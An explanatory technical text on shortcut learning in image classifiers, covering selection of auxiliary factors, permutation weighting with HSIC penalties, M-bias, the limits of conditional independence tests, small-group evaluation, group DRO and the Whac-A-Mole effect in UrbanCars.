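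Both tests assume independence by default, so the algorithm keeps a factor only if the evidence of dependence is significant at the 0.001 level. Zheng and Makar chose this strict level because they run many tests. It keeps redundant factors out, but it also makes it easier to miss a real shortcut in a small dataset, which is usually the worse mistake for robustness. Schrouff and colleagues tested the effect of leaving a shortcut out by adding a green cross to their digit images, in a position that correlated with the digit, and balancing the data only for the colour of the noise. The network scored 77% on its training distribution. When neither colour nor cross correlated with the digit, it scored 65% overall and 56% in its worst group.

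Factors that nearly duplicate each other cause another problem. If a collection recorded both the make of scanner and the letter "R" seen in the PadChest X-rays, and the two always occurred together, neither would add information about the diagnosis once we knew the other. The target test would discard both, and the model could go on using either. Discarding one factor at a time and then repeating the tests would avoid this. More generally, the results of such tests are not independent. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) proposes a measure of how strongly the results interact, and uses it to adjust the significance thresholds.

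### Compressing the image

Zheng and Makar test for independence with a kernel method, which checks whether any function of one variable still correlates with a function of another after accounting for the variables held fixed. Such tests detect dependence less reliably when a variable has many dimensions, and even a small colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152.

They therefore train a network to predict all the recorded factors from the image, and run the image test on its predictions s(X) instead of the pixels. With twelve factors, this reduces the image to twelve predictions. They train the network on one part of the data and run the test on the other.

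This works only if the network detects the factor itself in the image. In the earlier hospital, where sex and pneumonia agree in 90% of cases, a network could predict the patient's sex from the lungs alone and be right 90% of the time. Once we knew the diagnosis, its predictions would give us no more information about sex, so the test would miss the shortcut. To rule this out, Zheng and Makar assume that some function available to the network predicts every image factor perfectly. For yes-or-no factors, an error rate below the share of the smallest group is enough. In Makar and D'Amour's training data, men with pneumonia were 3% of the cases, so the network would have to be wrong about the sex of fewer than 3% of patients.

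### Weights and a penalty for any kind of factor

The next step is to balance the data for the selected factors. Counting the cases in each group does not work for a continuous factor such as age, so Zheng and Makar use permutation weighting. They make a copy of the data in which they shuffle the targets at random among the cases. This breaks every link between target and factors but leaves their overall frequencies unchanged. They then train a classifier to tell from a case's target and factors whether it comes from the original or the shuffled copy. If η(y, v) is the predicted probability of "shuffled", the weight is

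u(y, v) = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v)) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v).

In Makar and D'Amour's data, shuffling raises the share of men with pneumonia from 3% to about 20%. Records of such men are therefore 6.6 times as common in the shuffled data as in the original, which gives the same weight as before. The method requires overlap, and its weights are only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities.

For the penalty, Zheng and Makar replace the MMD with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the dependence between two variables of any type. Formally, it is the squared size of an operator that contains the covariances between all test functions of one variable and all test functions of the other. In practice one computes it from similarities between pairs of cases:

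HSIC = average over all pairs i, j of k̃(φ_i, φ_j) · l̃(v_i, v_j).

Here k compares two representations, l compares two lists of factor values, and the tildes mean that we first subtract the average similarities of each case. The HSIC is large if cases with similar factors tend to have similar representations. With the kernels that Zheng and Makar use, it is zero only if the representation is independent of the factors. For one yes-or-no factor, it is the squared MMD times a constant. For twelve such factors, it replaces more than 8 million MMDs between pairs of factor combinations. Because l compares whole lists of factors, the HSIC detects a representation that depends only on whether two factors are equal, which a sum of separate penalties would miss.

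Training minimizes the weighted loss plus α times the weighted HSIC. Zheng and Makar choose α and the kernel width much as Makar and colleagues chose α, but they test whether the HSIC is significant by shuffling the held-out data 100 times. A model that passes may still depend on the factors, but too weakly for the test to detect. Zheng and Makar also extend the earlier argument that the penalty makes learning more efficient, but only work it out for a linear model with one factor.

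### What the experiments tested

In the first experiment, Zheng and Makar made their own version of Waterbirds and added small black patches to some images to imitate camera artifacts. The background matched the bird in about 75% of training images, and the patches matched it in about 65%. They also generated ten redundant factors that were related to the type of bird but did not affect the image.

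With compression, the procedure found both image factors in all ten runs. With the image test run on the pixels, it found both in only one run and one of the two in each of the other nine. The redundant factors were fairly easy to exclude, though. Each was present in only about 1% of images, so about 90% of images had none.

When Zheng and Makar reversed both correlations, their full method had the highest AUROC. The penalty appears to have contributed more than the selection of factors, since models with an HSIC penalty on all twelve factors, or on the incomplete lists from the pixel tests, did better than a model that used the correct two factors only for weighting.

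The second experiment used real retina photographs with five grades of disease. Its only factor, again an artificial patch, agreed with the presence or absence of disease in 90% of training images. The table shows the average AUROC over ten runs, with the reported errors in brackets.

| Training method | Correlation reversed | No correlation | As in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 (0.009) | 0.82 (0.003) | 0.92 (0.001) |
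| Weights only | 0.68 (0.015) | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Weights and HSIC penalty | 0.72 (0.026) | 0.83 (0.007) | 0.91 (0.007) |

Under the reversed correlation, Zheng and Makar's method improved on ordinary training by 0.03, although they write that it "vastly outperforms" the others. If the brackets contain standard errors, according to the table's heading, the improvement is about one standard error of the difference and could easily be chance. If they contain standard deviations, according to the caption, it is more than three standard errors. Either way, the model was far from invariant, since its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.72. There was only one factor and so nothing to select, which means the evidence for choosing among many factors comes entirely from the bird data.

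### Can balancing on an extra variable do harm?

Zheng and Makar say that one could skip the selection and balance on every recorded factor, though the estimates would be more erratic. This is right under their assumptions, but without them an extra variable can cause worse problems than noise.

Researchers who estimate how a treatment affects an outcome have long argued about which variables to control for, meaning which to hold fixed when comparing cases. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains how to choose them. A good set of controls closes every non-causal path between treatment and outcome, leaves the causal paths alone and opens no new path. Controlling for everything that precedes the treatment does not always achieve this.

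Prediction seems to be a different problem, since nobody is estimating an effect. But on the balanced distribution, images with target y are distributed as

P°(x | y) = Σ_v P(x | y, v) · P(v),

which is the standard formula for the effect of y on x when we control for v. Balancing treats the disease as the treatment and the image as the outcome. The rules about opening and closing paths therefore carry over directly. Sugar intake, for example, corresponds to a variable that affects only the treatment. Cinelli and colleagues call such a control neutral, because it causes no bias but may make the estimate less precise, and Zheng and Makar expect the same of their redundant factors.

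Whether to control for a variable can still depend on the aim. A chest drain lies on a causal path from a collapsed lung to the X-ray, so someone estimating the total effect of the disease on the image should not control for it. But a robust model should ignore the drain, so here we want to block that path. Prediction here concerns the direct effect of the disease on the image, excluding any effect through the auxiliary factors.

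### M-bias

The clearest example of a bad control is a variable with two hidden causes, one related to the treatment and the other to the outcome. Controlling for it produces M-bias, named for the M shape of its causal graph.

Consider a hospital that records whether each patient attends its outpatient clinic. Patients attend if they have a weak immune system, a pacemaker or both. A weak immune system makes pneumonia more likely, and a pacemaker is visible on a chest X-ray. The hospital's dataset records neither of these. The path is

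pneumonia ← weak immune system → clinic ← pacemaker → image.

The clinic is a collider, so the path is closed. Suppose half the patients have a weak immune system and, independently, half have a pacemaker. Suppose also that the rate of pneumonia is 80% among patients with a weak immune system and 20% among the rest. Then 60% of clinic patients have pneumonia, compared with 20% of other patients, so an engineer might well decide to balance the data for clinic attendance. The table shows the share of patients with pneumonia before and after balancing.

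| Patients | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| With a pacemaker | 50% | 40% |
| Without a pacemaker | 50% | 61% |
| – attending the clinic | 80% | 73% |
| – not attending | 20% | 50% |

Before weighting, having a pacemaker does not help predict pneumonia. Patients without one are either clinic patients, who must then have a weak immune system, or people healthy enough to stay away. The first group has a high rate of pneumonia and the second a low rate, and together they average the same rate as patients with a pacemaker. The weights raise the low rate to 50%, so pneumonia becomes more common among patients without a pacemaker than among those with one. A model trained on the weighted data can therefore learn to treat a pacemaker as a sign of health, although this association exists in no hospital.

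An HSIC penalty could counteract this if it is strong enough, because it discourages any representation related to clinic attendance, and the pacemaker is related to attendance. The weights alone make the problem worse.

Zheng and Makar's tests would not prevent this mistake. Attendance is related to pneumonia, and it is related to the image even among patients with the same diagnosis, so it passes both tests without affecting the image. The tests rely on the assumption that the target and the recorded factors alone generate the image, which is false here. Their proof concludes that a factor which still depends on the image must be a cause or an effect of it, and this excludes an unrecorded common cause such as the pacemaker. If the hospital did record pacemakers, the image test would discard clinic attendance and keep the pacemaker. Every weight would then be 1, because pacemakers are unrelated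 to pneumonia.

Sometimes a model can learn a shortcut whether or not we balance the data. Suppose the clinic has its own scanner, so that attendance also affects the image. The model can then use the scanner if we don't balance and the pacemaker if we do. Cinelli and colleagues describe the corresponding case for causal effects as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". We can't determine which bias is larger from the graph alone.

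We cannot tell the direction of M-bias from it either. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) derives exact formulas showing that the direction depends on how the two causes combine. If both causes make clinic attendance more likely, they become negatively related among attenders, among non-attenders or in both groups. If one makes attendance more likely and the other less, they become positively related in at least one group.

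### How large is M-bias?

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculate the size of M-bias for linear models. Let a and b be the correlations of one hidden cause with the treatment and with the control variable, and c and d the correlations of the other hidden cause with the control variable and with the outcome. If the treatment has no effect, controlling for the variable produces an apparent effect of size

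abcd / (1 − (ab)²).

This bias is close to the product of four correlations, so it is usually tiny. It is 0.0016 if all four are 0.2, and 0.0082 if they are all 0.3. It becomes serious only when the correlations are very strong.

Leaving the variable out is often riskier. If it also directly affects both treatment and outcome, and all six links have strength 0.2, controlling for it reduces the bias from 0.056 to 0.0017. If instead the two hidden causes are correlated at 0.2, controlling for the variable still reduces the bias by a factor of 1.4.

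Ding and Miratrix apply this to a dispute between the statistician Donald Rubin and Judea Pearl over whether a study of smoking and lung cancer should control for seat belt use. Pearl warned that seat belt use might reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which influences smoking, and their attitude to health, which influences cancer risk. Rubin thought such exact structures were rare. Ding and Miratrix agree with Pearl that controlling for seat belt use would cause bias if the two attitudes were independent, but they doubt that they are, since income and family background probably influence both. They conclude that, except in extreme cases, controlling for everything that precedes the treatment is reasonable in linear systems.

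This is less reassuring for images. Ding and Miratrix remark that nearly deterministic relations are rare in the social sciences, but a pacemaker or a type of scanner may be unmistakable in an X-ray. The correlation d is then close to 1, and with the other three at 0.3 the bias is 0.027 instead of 0.008. In the clinic example the four correlations are about 0.6, 0.58, 0.58 and 1, and their product is 0.2, close to the gap of 21 percentage points in the table. The formula is for linear regression, so it is only a rough guide to how much a trained neural network would be affected.

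If a recorded variable plausibly affects the image and correlates with the target, we should normally balance on it, even if it might also be a collider. If it has no plausible effect on the image, we should normally leave it out, because balancing on it has little benefit and could introduce M-bias. Both judgements require knowledge of how the data arose because, as Cinelli and colleagues emphasize, we cannot tell from the data alone whether a variable is a good control.

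### Shortcuts that overlap with legitimate features

Removing even a correctly identified shortcut can also suppress core features. On the balanced distribution, the HSIC penalty leaves core features intact only if they are independent of the image factors given the target. If the recorded diagnosis is too coarse, as in the earlier example from Parikh and colleagues, signs of severity can carry information about an image factor, and a penalty on that factor will suppress them too.

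*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* examines a similar problem with simpler penalties, which shrink the coefficients of a linear model. The model's features were known causes of the target, unidentified causes, and shortcuts. Most of the methods left the known causes unpenalized, but the penalties did not distinguish the unidentified causes from the shortcuts. On synthetic data, all the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with the known causes. When it also correlated with the unidentified causes, the standard penalties failed, and one that favours models with few features put all the weight on the shortcut, because one shortcut could replace two real causes.

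The only method that still worked penalizes each feature according to its estimated causal effect. But the experimenters had set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had effectively specified which feature was the shortcut. On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce the use of the shortcut also made the predictions worse. These results show that it is hard to penalize a shortcut without affecting the real causes that correlate with it. They do not show how often Zheng and Makar's penalty would have this problem, because none of these methods uses the HSIC or balances the data.

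The choice also depends on whether the correlation will change. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) finds that including a spurious variable improves predictions as long as its relation to the target is stable, and harms them if the variable itself shifts strongly. The proposed method uses several training environments to learn which variables to use in each new environment, based on the distribution of its inputs. This requires training environments whose shifts resemble the later ones, and it loses the guarantee of equal risk across the whole family.

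### Protected attributes

The selection procedure identifies factors that could make a model's performance unstable. Zheng and Makar caution that this may be the wrong criterion for fairness, where people may want invariance to a sensitive attribute chosen in advance. The tests could discard race because it was unrelated to the diagnosis in the training data, or because the dataset contained too few minority patients to establish a dependence. Neither would be a good reason to stop checking the model's predictions for minority patients. An attribute protected by law or policy should therefore stay on the list regardless of the test results.

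Auditors also have to choose which variables to hold fixed when they check a model for discrimination. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six equally educated employees, three white and three black. A classifier predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B. Two of the white employees and one of the black employees live in A. If an auditor compares only people from the same suburb, race makes no difference to the prediction. Without that restriction, two thirds of the white employees and one third of the black employees get the high prediction.

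Xu and colleagues regard the suburb as a collider, influenced by both race and salary, and argue that holding it fixed hides the discrimination. One could also object that the classifier uses the suburb as an input, so holding it fixed would hide any effect race has on the prediction through the suburb. On either view, the auditor needs a reason for treating the suburb as a legitimate basis for predicting salaries. Xu and colleagues leave the decision about legitimacy to the regulator, whose policy specifies which causes of the outcome an audit may hold fixed.

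## How much more data do training and testing need as factors are added?

With k yes-or-no factors and a yes-or-no target there are 2^(k+1) groups, so each new factor doubles the number of groups. If a hospital could collect the same number of images for every group, another factor would only double the number of images needed. But most datasets are drawn roughly at random, so the size of the rarest group matters more than the number of groups.

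Suppose half the patients have pneumonia and each factor independently agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases, in the way that being a woman agreed with being sick in the earlier hospital. Cases in which every factor points to the wrong diagnosis contradict the shortcuts most strongly.

| Factors | Groups | Share where all factors disagree | Expected number in 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5% | 400 |
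| 2 | 8 | 0.25% | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.0125% | 1 |

These cases include both sick and healthy patients, so they form two groups. With three factors, each group contains 0.5 patients on average, and there is about an 85% chance that at least one is empty. Each added factor multiplies the number of random draws needed for the rarest group by 20. Correlated exceptions would not help much. If the same patients broke both correlations in the two-factor case, both factors would still disagree in 5% of patients, but the groups in which only one factor disagrees would be empty.

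### What the balancing weights cost

The usual measure of how much precision the balancing weights cost is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ u_i)² / Σ u_i²,

where u_i is the weight of case i. If the loss is about equally variable in every group, a weighted average over n cases is as noisy as a plain average over n_eff cases. Equal weights give n_eff = n, and if one case carries all the weight, n_eff = 1.

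With one factor, the weights are 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 for patients whose sex does not match the diagnosis and 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53 for the rest. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.53² ≈ 5.3, so the effective sample size is 1 / 5.3, or about 19%, of the data.

With two factors, sex and scanner also correlate with each other, because both follow the diagnosis. Women imaged on the new scanner, for example, make up 45.25% of all patients but only 0.25% of the healthy ones. The largest weight is therefore 0.4525 / 0.0025 = 181, and the effective sample falls to about 1.2%, or 97 of 8,000 patients. The 20 patients whose sex and scanner both go against the diagnosis carry 45% of the total weight, yet only about one in seven training batches of 64 images contains any of them. Weights that make all eight groups count equally are a little less extreme, with a maximum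 of 100 and an effective sample of 3.6%. With either set of weights, leaving out a factor that has no effect on the image greatly reduces the data needed.

### Empty groups

If a group is empty, overlap has failed in the sample, and no weighting can recover the group because it has no cases to weight. The effective sample size does not reveal this problem and can even increase. With three factors and the expected number of cases in every group, it would be about 0.07% of the data. If both groups in which all three factors disagree with the diagnosis are missing, the largest remaining weight is 10 and the effective sample size appears to be 34% of the data. Yet the missing groups should make up 43% of the balanced distribution. Among patients whose three factors all indicate the same diagnosis, the factors still determine the diagnosis perfectly, and a model can go on using them. An engineer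 should therefore count the cases in each group before calculating anything else.

Predictions for a missing group require an assumption, for example that each factor changes the image in the same way whatever the values of the others.

### Continuous variables and the limits of independence tests

Conditional independence, A ⊥ B | Z, is hard to test when Z includes a continuous variable such as age, because practically every patient has a different value. Such tests arise in factor selection if age is among the variables held fixed, and in checks of separation if the target is a continuous quantity such as blood pressure.

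A test has valid level α if its false-alarm rate is at most α for every distribution in which A and B are independent given Z. Its power is the chance that it detects a real dependence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that when Z is continuous, a test with valid level α has power of at most α against every dependent distribution, at every sample size. At the 5% level, such a test is no more likely to detect a dependence than a procedure that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time.

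The proof works by hiding one variable in another. Suppose a model's predictions depend on sex even among patients of the same age. Now suppose we write each age to many decimal places and replace the digits from the tenth place onwards with a code for the patient's sex. The ages have hardly changed, so a test that detected the dependence before will normally still report it. But the exact age now reveals the patient's sex, so sex adds no information once age is known, and the test's result is a false positive. Shah and Peters show that some other encoding would fool a test that inspects the late digits.

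The theorem does not apply if Z has only a few values, because we can then test for ordinary independence at each value and combine the results. Separation given a yes-or-no diagnosis is therefore testable. But conditioning on eleven binary factors and the diagnosis creates 4,096 strata, many of them too small to test. If we divide age into bands, age still varies within each band and can make two otherwise unrelated variables look dependent.

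For continuous Z, power requires assumptions that rule out strange distributions like the one with sex hidden in the digits. Shah and Peters propose a test in which the user predicts A from Z and B from Z by regression, and multiplies the two prediction errors for each case:

R_i = (a_i − â(z_i)) · (b_i − b̂(z_i)), T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R).

If A and B are independent given Z and the regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal in large samples. Apart from some technical conditions, the product of the regressions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. This requirement is mild when the averages of A and B change smoothly with a single variable such as age, but the user still must know the problem well enough to choose a suitable regression method. The test also misses some dependences. For example, if a model favours women among the young and men among the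 old by the same amount, the products cancel and T stays near zero.

Testing is also possible when the distribution of A given Z is known, for example if a hospital assigns patients to scanners by lottery. The kernel test that Zheng and Makar use to select factors has a weaker guarantee. For any one distribution, its false-alarm rate approaches the correct level as the sample grows, but by the theorem, no single sample size is large enough for all distributions unless the test has no power.

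### How many test cases does each group need?

To estimate an accuracy of 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a group needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 cases.

If the tester can sample the groups equally, that comes to about 2,000 cases for two factors and 15,700 for five. The rarest groups in the two-factor example each contain 0.125% of patients, so if cases arrive at random, collecting 246 from one of those groups takes about 197,000 draws. With five factors it would take about 1.6 billion.

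Even with equal samples, the 95% confidence level applies to each group separately, so about three of the 64 estimates will be off by more than 5 points. Keeping all 64 within that margin at once requires about 720 cases per group, or 46,000 altogether.

Real test sets fall well short of this. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses an evaluation set of 5,000 drawn from the records of diabetes patients in US hospitals. Of its 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of sex, age band and ethnicity had fewer than ten members.

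### The lowest of many noisy scores

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is the standard score for robustness to shortcuts. When groups are small, the measured score is too low on average, because an unlucky sample in any one group can lower the minimum, but raising it requires lucky samples in every low-scoring group. The minimum is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of the measured minimum is at most the true minimum.

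Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 80% in every group. The lowest measured accuracy is then, on average:

| Test cases per group | 8 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 246 | 76% | 74% |
| 25 | 68% | 60% |

A model tested on more factors will therefore appear less robust even if nothing about it has changed.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual summaries of differences between groups have the same defect, including the gap between the best and worst group. They divided 5,000 simulated people into anything from 5 to 150 equal groups, and every measure overstated the true differences, by more as the groups became smaller. For the variance of accuracy between groups, they derive the size of the error:

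expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ_g²,

where σ_g is the standard error of the accuracy in group g. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% everywhere, the second term is 0.0032. A model that treats everyone equally well would then seem to have group accuracies with a standard deviation of nearly 6 points.

The remedy is to subtract an estimate of the second term. The bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on many resamples of the data, adds a second source of noise, so confidence intervals based on it need a further correction. In the simulation with equal groups and equal accuracy, neither the ordinary 95% intervals nor those with a single correction contained the true variance in any of 1,000 runs. With corrections for both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained it. Lum and colleagues also examined an income classifier on census data.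 Its true-positive rate seemed to differ clearly by race and by age without the corrections, but the corrected intervals included zero. This does not prove that the rates are equal, and the corrected variance does not show which group is badly served.

### Borrowing strength from related groups

Six patients can tell us little on their own, but hundreds of others share their sex, age band or ethnicity. *SureMap*, a 2024 paper on evaluating models group by group, describes the two extremes. A separate average for each group is unbiased but very noisy when the group is small, and using the overall average for everyone has little noise but is wrong whenever the groups differ, as *SureMap* (2024) points out. Herlihy and colleagues choose a point in between by regression. In its simplest form, the model for the accuracy of a combination a is

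μ_a = overall level + one effect per attribute value + one effect for the combination a.

A penalty shrinks the effects and sets many of them to zero. Cross-validation determines how strong the penalty is. The method returns the separate averages if there is no penalty, and a single number for everybody if the penalty is very strong.

On samples of 5,000 from the diabetes data, this method was considerably more accurate than averaging each group separately, especially for groups of at most 25 people. Two older statistical methods that pull every group's estimate towards a common mean did about as well overall. Herlihy and colleagues' confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% through sampling alone would take about 56% more data, so this is a useful saving, but it is small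 compared with the shortages described above.

This approach introduces bias, which is greatest where separate checks on each factor also fail. In the earlier example of a model that is wrong exactly when V1 = V2, no single attribute affects accuracy, and only combinations do. With few cases, the penalty removes the effects of combinations first. Herlihy and colleagues can test whether extra effects improve the fit, but for the false-negative rate they detected no differences between groups and concluded that the sample was too small to tell whether any existed.

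### Collecting, discarding and refitting

The most direct remedy for training is to collect more cases from the rare groups. In the two-factor example, getting 200 patients in each of the eight groups would take 1,600 records if the hospital could search for the right patients, and about 160,000 if it had to take patients as they arrived.

Subsampling needs no new data. It discards cases until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 800 of the 8,000 patients when balancing one factor and about 80 when balancing two. Deep feature reweighting reduces the effect of this loss by training the network on the full dataset and using the balanced subset only to refit the last layer. This assumes that the network learns the core features even from unbalanced data but gives them too little weight.

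The refitting method works well when the subset is large enough. A comparison in *SAGE* (September 2026) reports that it reaches worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the auxiliary factor is gender. Both datasets have only one shortcut and four groups.

### Training for the worst group

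Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, keeps all the data and changes the objective. Instead of the average loss it minimizes the loss of the worst group:

minimize over models f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | group g].

Like a minimum accuracy for every group, this limits how high the risk can be in a new hospital without requiring equal risk everywhere.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) made the method practical for large networks. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it draws a case from one group and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the network in proportion to q_g. The weights therefore depend on how difficult each group is, rather than how rare. This made a large difference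 on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, where fixed weights based on group size did slightly worse than ordinary training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

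These results depend on limiting how closely the network fits its training data. A large network can memorize that data, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves the worst-group objective almost nothing to improve. With standard settings, group DRO reached 100% training accuracy in every group of CelebA but only 41.1% on the worst group of the test set, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's parameters raised worst-group test accuracy to 86.7%. Under the same penalty, ordinary training scored 37.8%, because a network that can no longer fit all the data fits the larger groups at the expense of the small ones.

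Models still generalize worse on small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This makes the algorithm fit small groups more closely. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

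In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as glasses, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the correct groups. The experiment changed both the key attribute and the number of groups, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the loss. Their convergence guarantee, which covers only convex problems, weakens as the number of groups m grows. To keep the bound on the error constant, the number of training steps must grow slightly faster than m², or more than 256-fold from 4 groups to 64.

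Later papers report different results for group DRO even with four groups. On Waterbirds, *SAGE* reports 89.9% for it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 78.6%, taken from an earlier benchmark, next to 91.2% for its own method. The two group DRO figures differ by more than 11 points, nearly as much as the lead that Park and colleagues report. On CelebA the figures for group DRO are close, at 88.9% and 89.0%, perhaps partly because the smallest training group there is about 25 times as large as in Waterbirds.

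### Eight training images per group

The standard benchmarks have more data in their smallest groups than several factors would leave. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the same methods with smaller groups. They used 1,000 images per dataset and one shortcut that agreed with the target in 98% of cases, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two minority groups. They made an exception for Follicles, a medical dataset, which they left unchanged with 93 training images in its smallest group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on much larger or less skewed test sets, except that Follicles and the blond-hair data kept roughly their original proportions.

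| Data | Uncorrected | Refitted last layer | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Camelyon17 tissue | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Refitting did best on Follicles, where it had 372 balanced images instead of 32. The comparison somewhat disadvantages refitting, because Delzer and Bender refitted on images the network had already seen, and the method works better with new ones. They also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although group DRO is normally used to train a network from the start.

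Choosing between versions of a model was as difficult as training one. When a group has only two validation images, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model that is right half the time gets a perfect score one time in four, and a model that is right 80% of the time misses a perfect score more than one time in three. On the smiling faces, group DRO reached 40.8% when Delzer and Bender gave it imperfect group labels from an automatic tool, but only 4.8% with the correct labels. They attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation sets. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided this problem on Waterbirds by making the validation set more balanced than the training set. They could do this because they composed the images themselves.

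Counterfactual knowledge distillation, in the last column of the table, is the only one of these methods that can work with an empty group. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the classifier was relying on something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. Many of these images fall in the rare groups. The teacher supplies the missing information. Here it was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have, but in practice it would be an expert, who would have many images to judge. Delzer and Bender expect the method to handle several shortcuts at once, but they tested it with only one.

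### Shifts inside a small group

Group DRO assumes that the training images of a group represent that group at test time. Ten images can hardly do so. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, therefore allow each group's distribution to change as well as its share of the population. The permitted distance is

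ε_g = ε / √n_g,

so the smaller the group, the larger the shift the model must withstand. They measure the distance in the network's last internal representation. During training, the algorithm moves each image's representation up to ε_g in the direction that increases the loss, and then proceeds as in group DRO.

Jo and colleagues changed the makeup of the rarest group between training and testing. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training data wore glasses, and all of those in the test data did. Group DRO scored 59.8% on the worst group and the hierarchical version scored 72.1%, averaged over three runs. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds shown against land were ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Group DRO scored 91.7% and the hierarchical version 93.7%. On the original datasets, the two methods scored within about a percentage point of each other.

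Glasses are in effect a second auxiliary factor here, and the training data has no blond men with glasses. The hierarchical method does better because it assumes that unseen images lie close to seen ones in the network's representation. How much this helps depends on the factor, and an engineer cannot check the assumption without examples from the missing group. Jo and colleagues' method reached 90.4% on the unmodified CelebA data, so it lost 18 points when the glasses appeared.

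## Why can removing one shortcut make a model rely more on another?

The glasses in Jo and colleagues' test appeared only after training. A second factor can also be present in the training data, and correcting the model for the first factor can then increase its errors on the second. Chen and colleagues found that correcting for one protected attribute can have this side effect on another. In image recognition, the effect is named after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

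### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

The name comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study the effect. Every image shows a car, and the model has to tell urban types, such as sedans, from country types, such as pickup trucks. The researchers pasted each car onto a street or a rural scene and put a second object next to it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background matches the car type in 95% of the 8,000 training images, and so does the object. Within each car type, whether the object matches is independent of whether the background does. These are the same proportions as in the earlier two-factor example, so only about 20 training images have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object.

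Li and colleagues measure accuracy on the same mix of images as in training, then report how much it changes on three other sets: images where only the background doesn't match the car (the background gap), images where only the object doesn't match (the object gap), and images where neither matches. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the last set, so a decline on the other two could go unnoticed. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points.

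| Method | Shortcut labels used | Accuracy on training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
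| Subsampling | Object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

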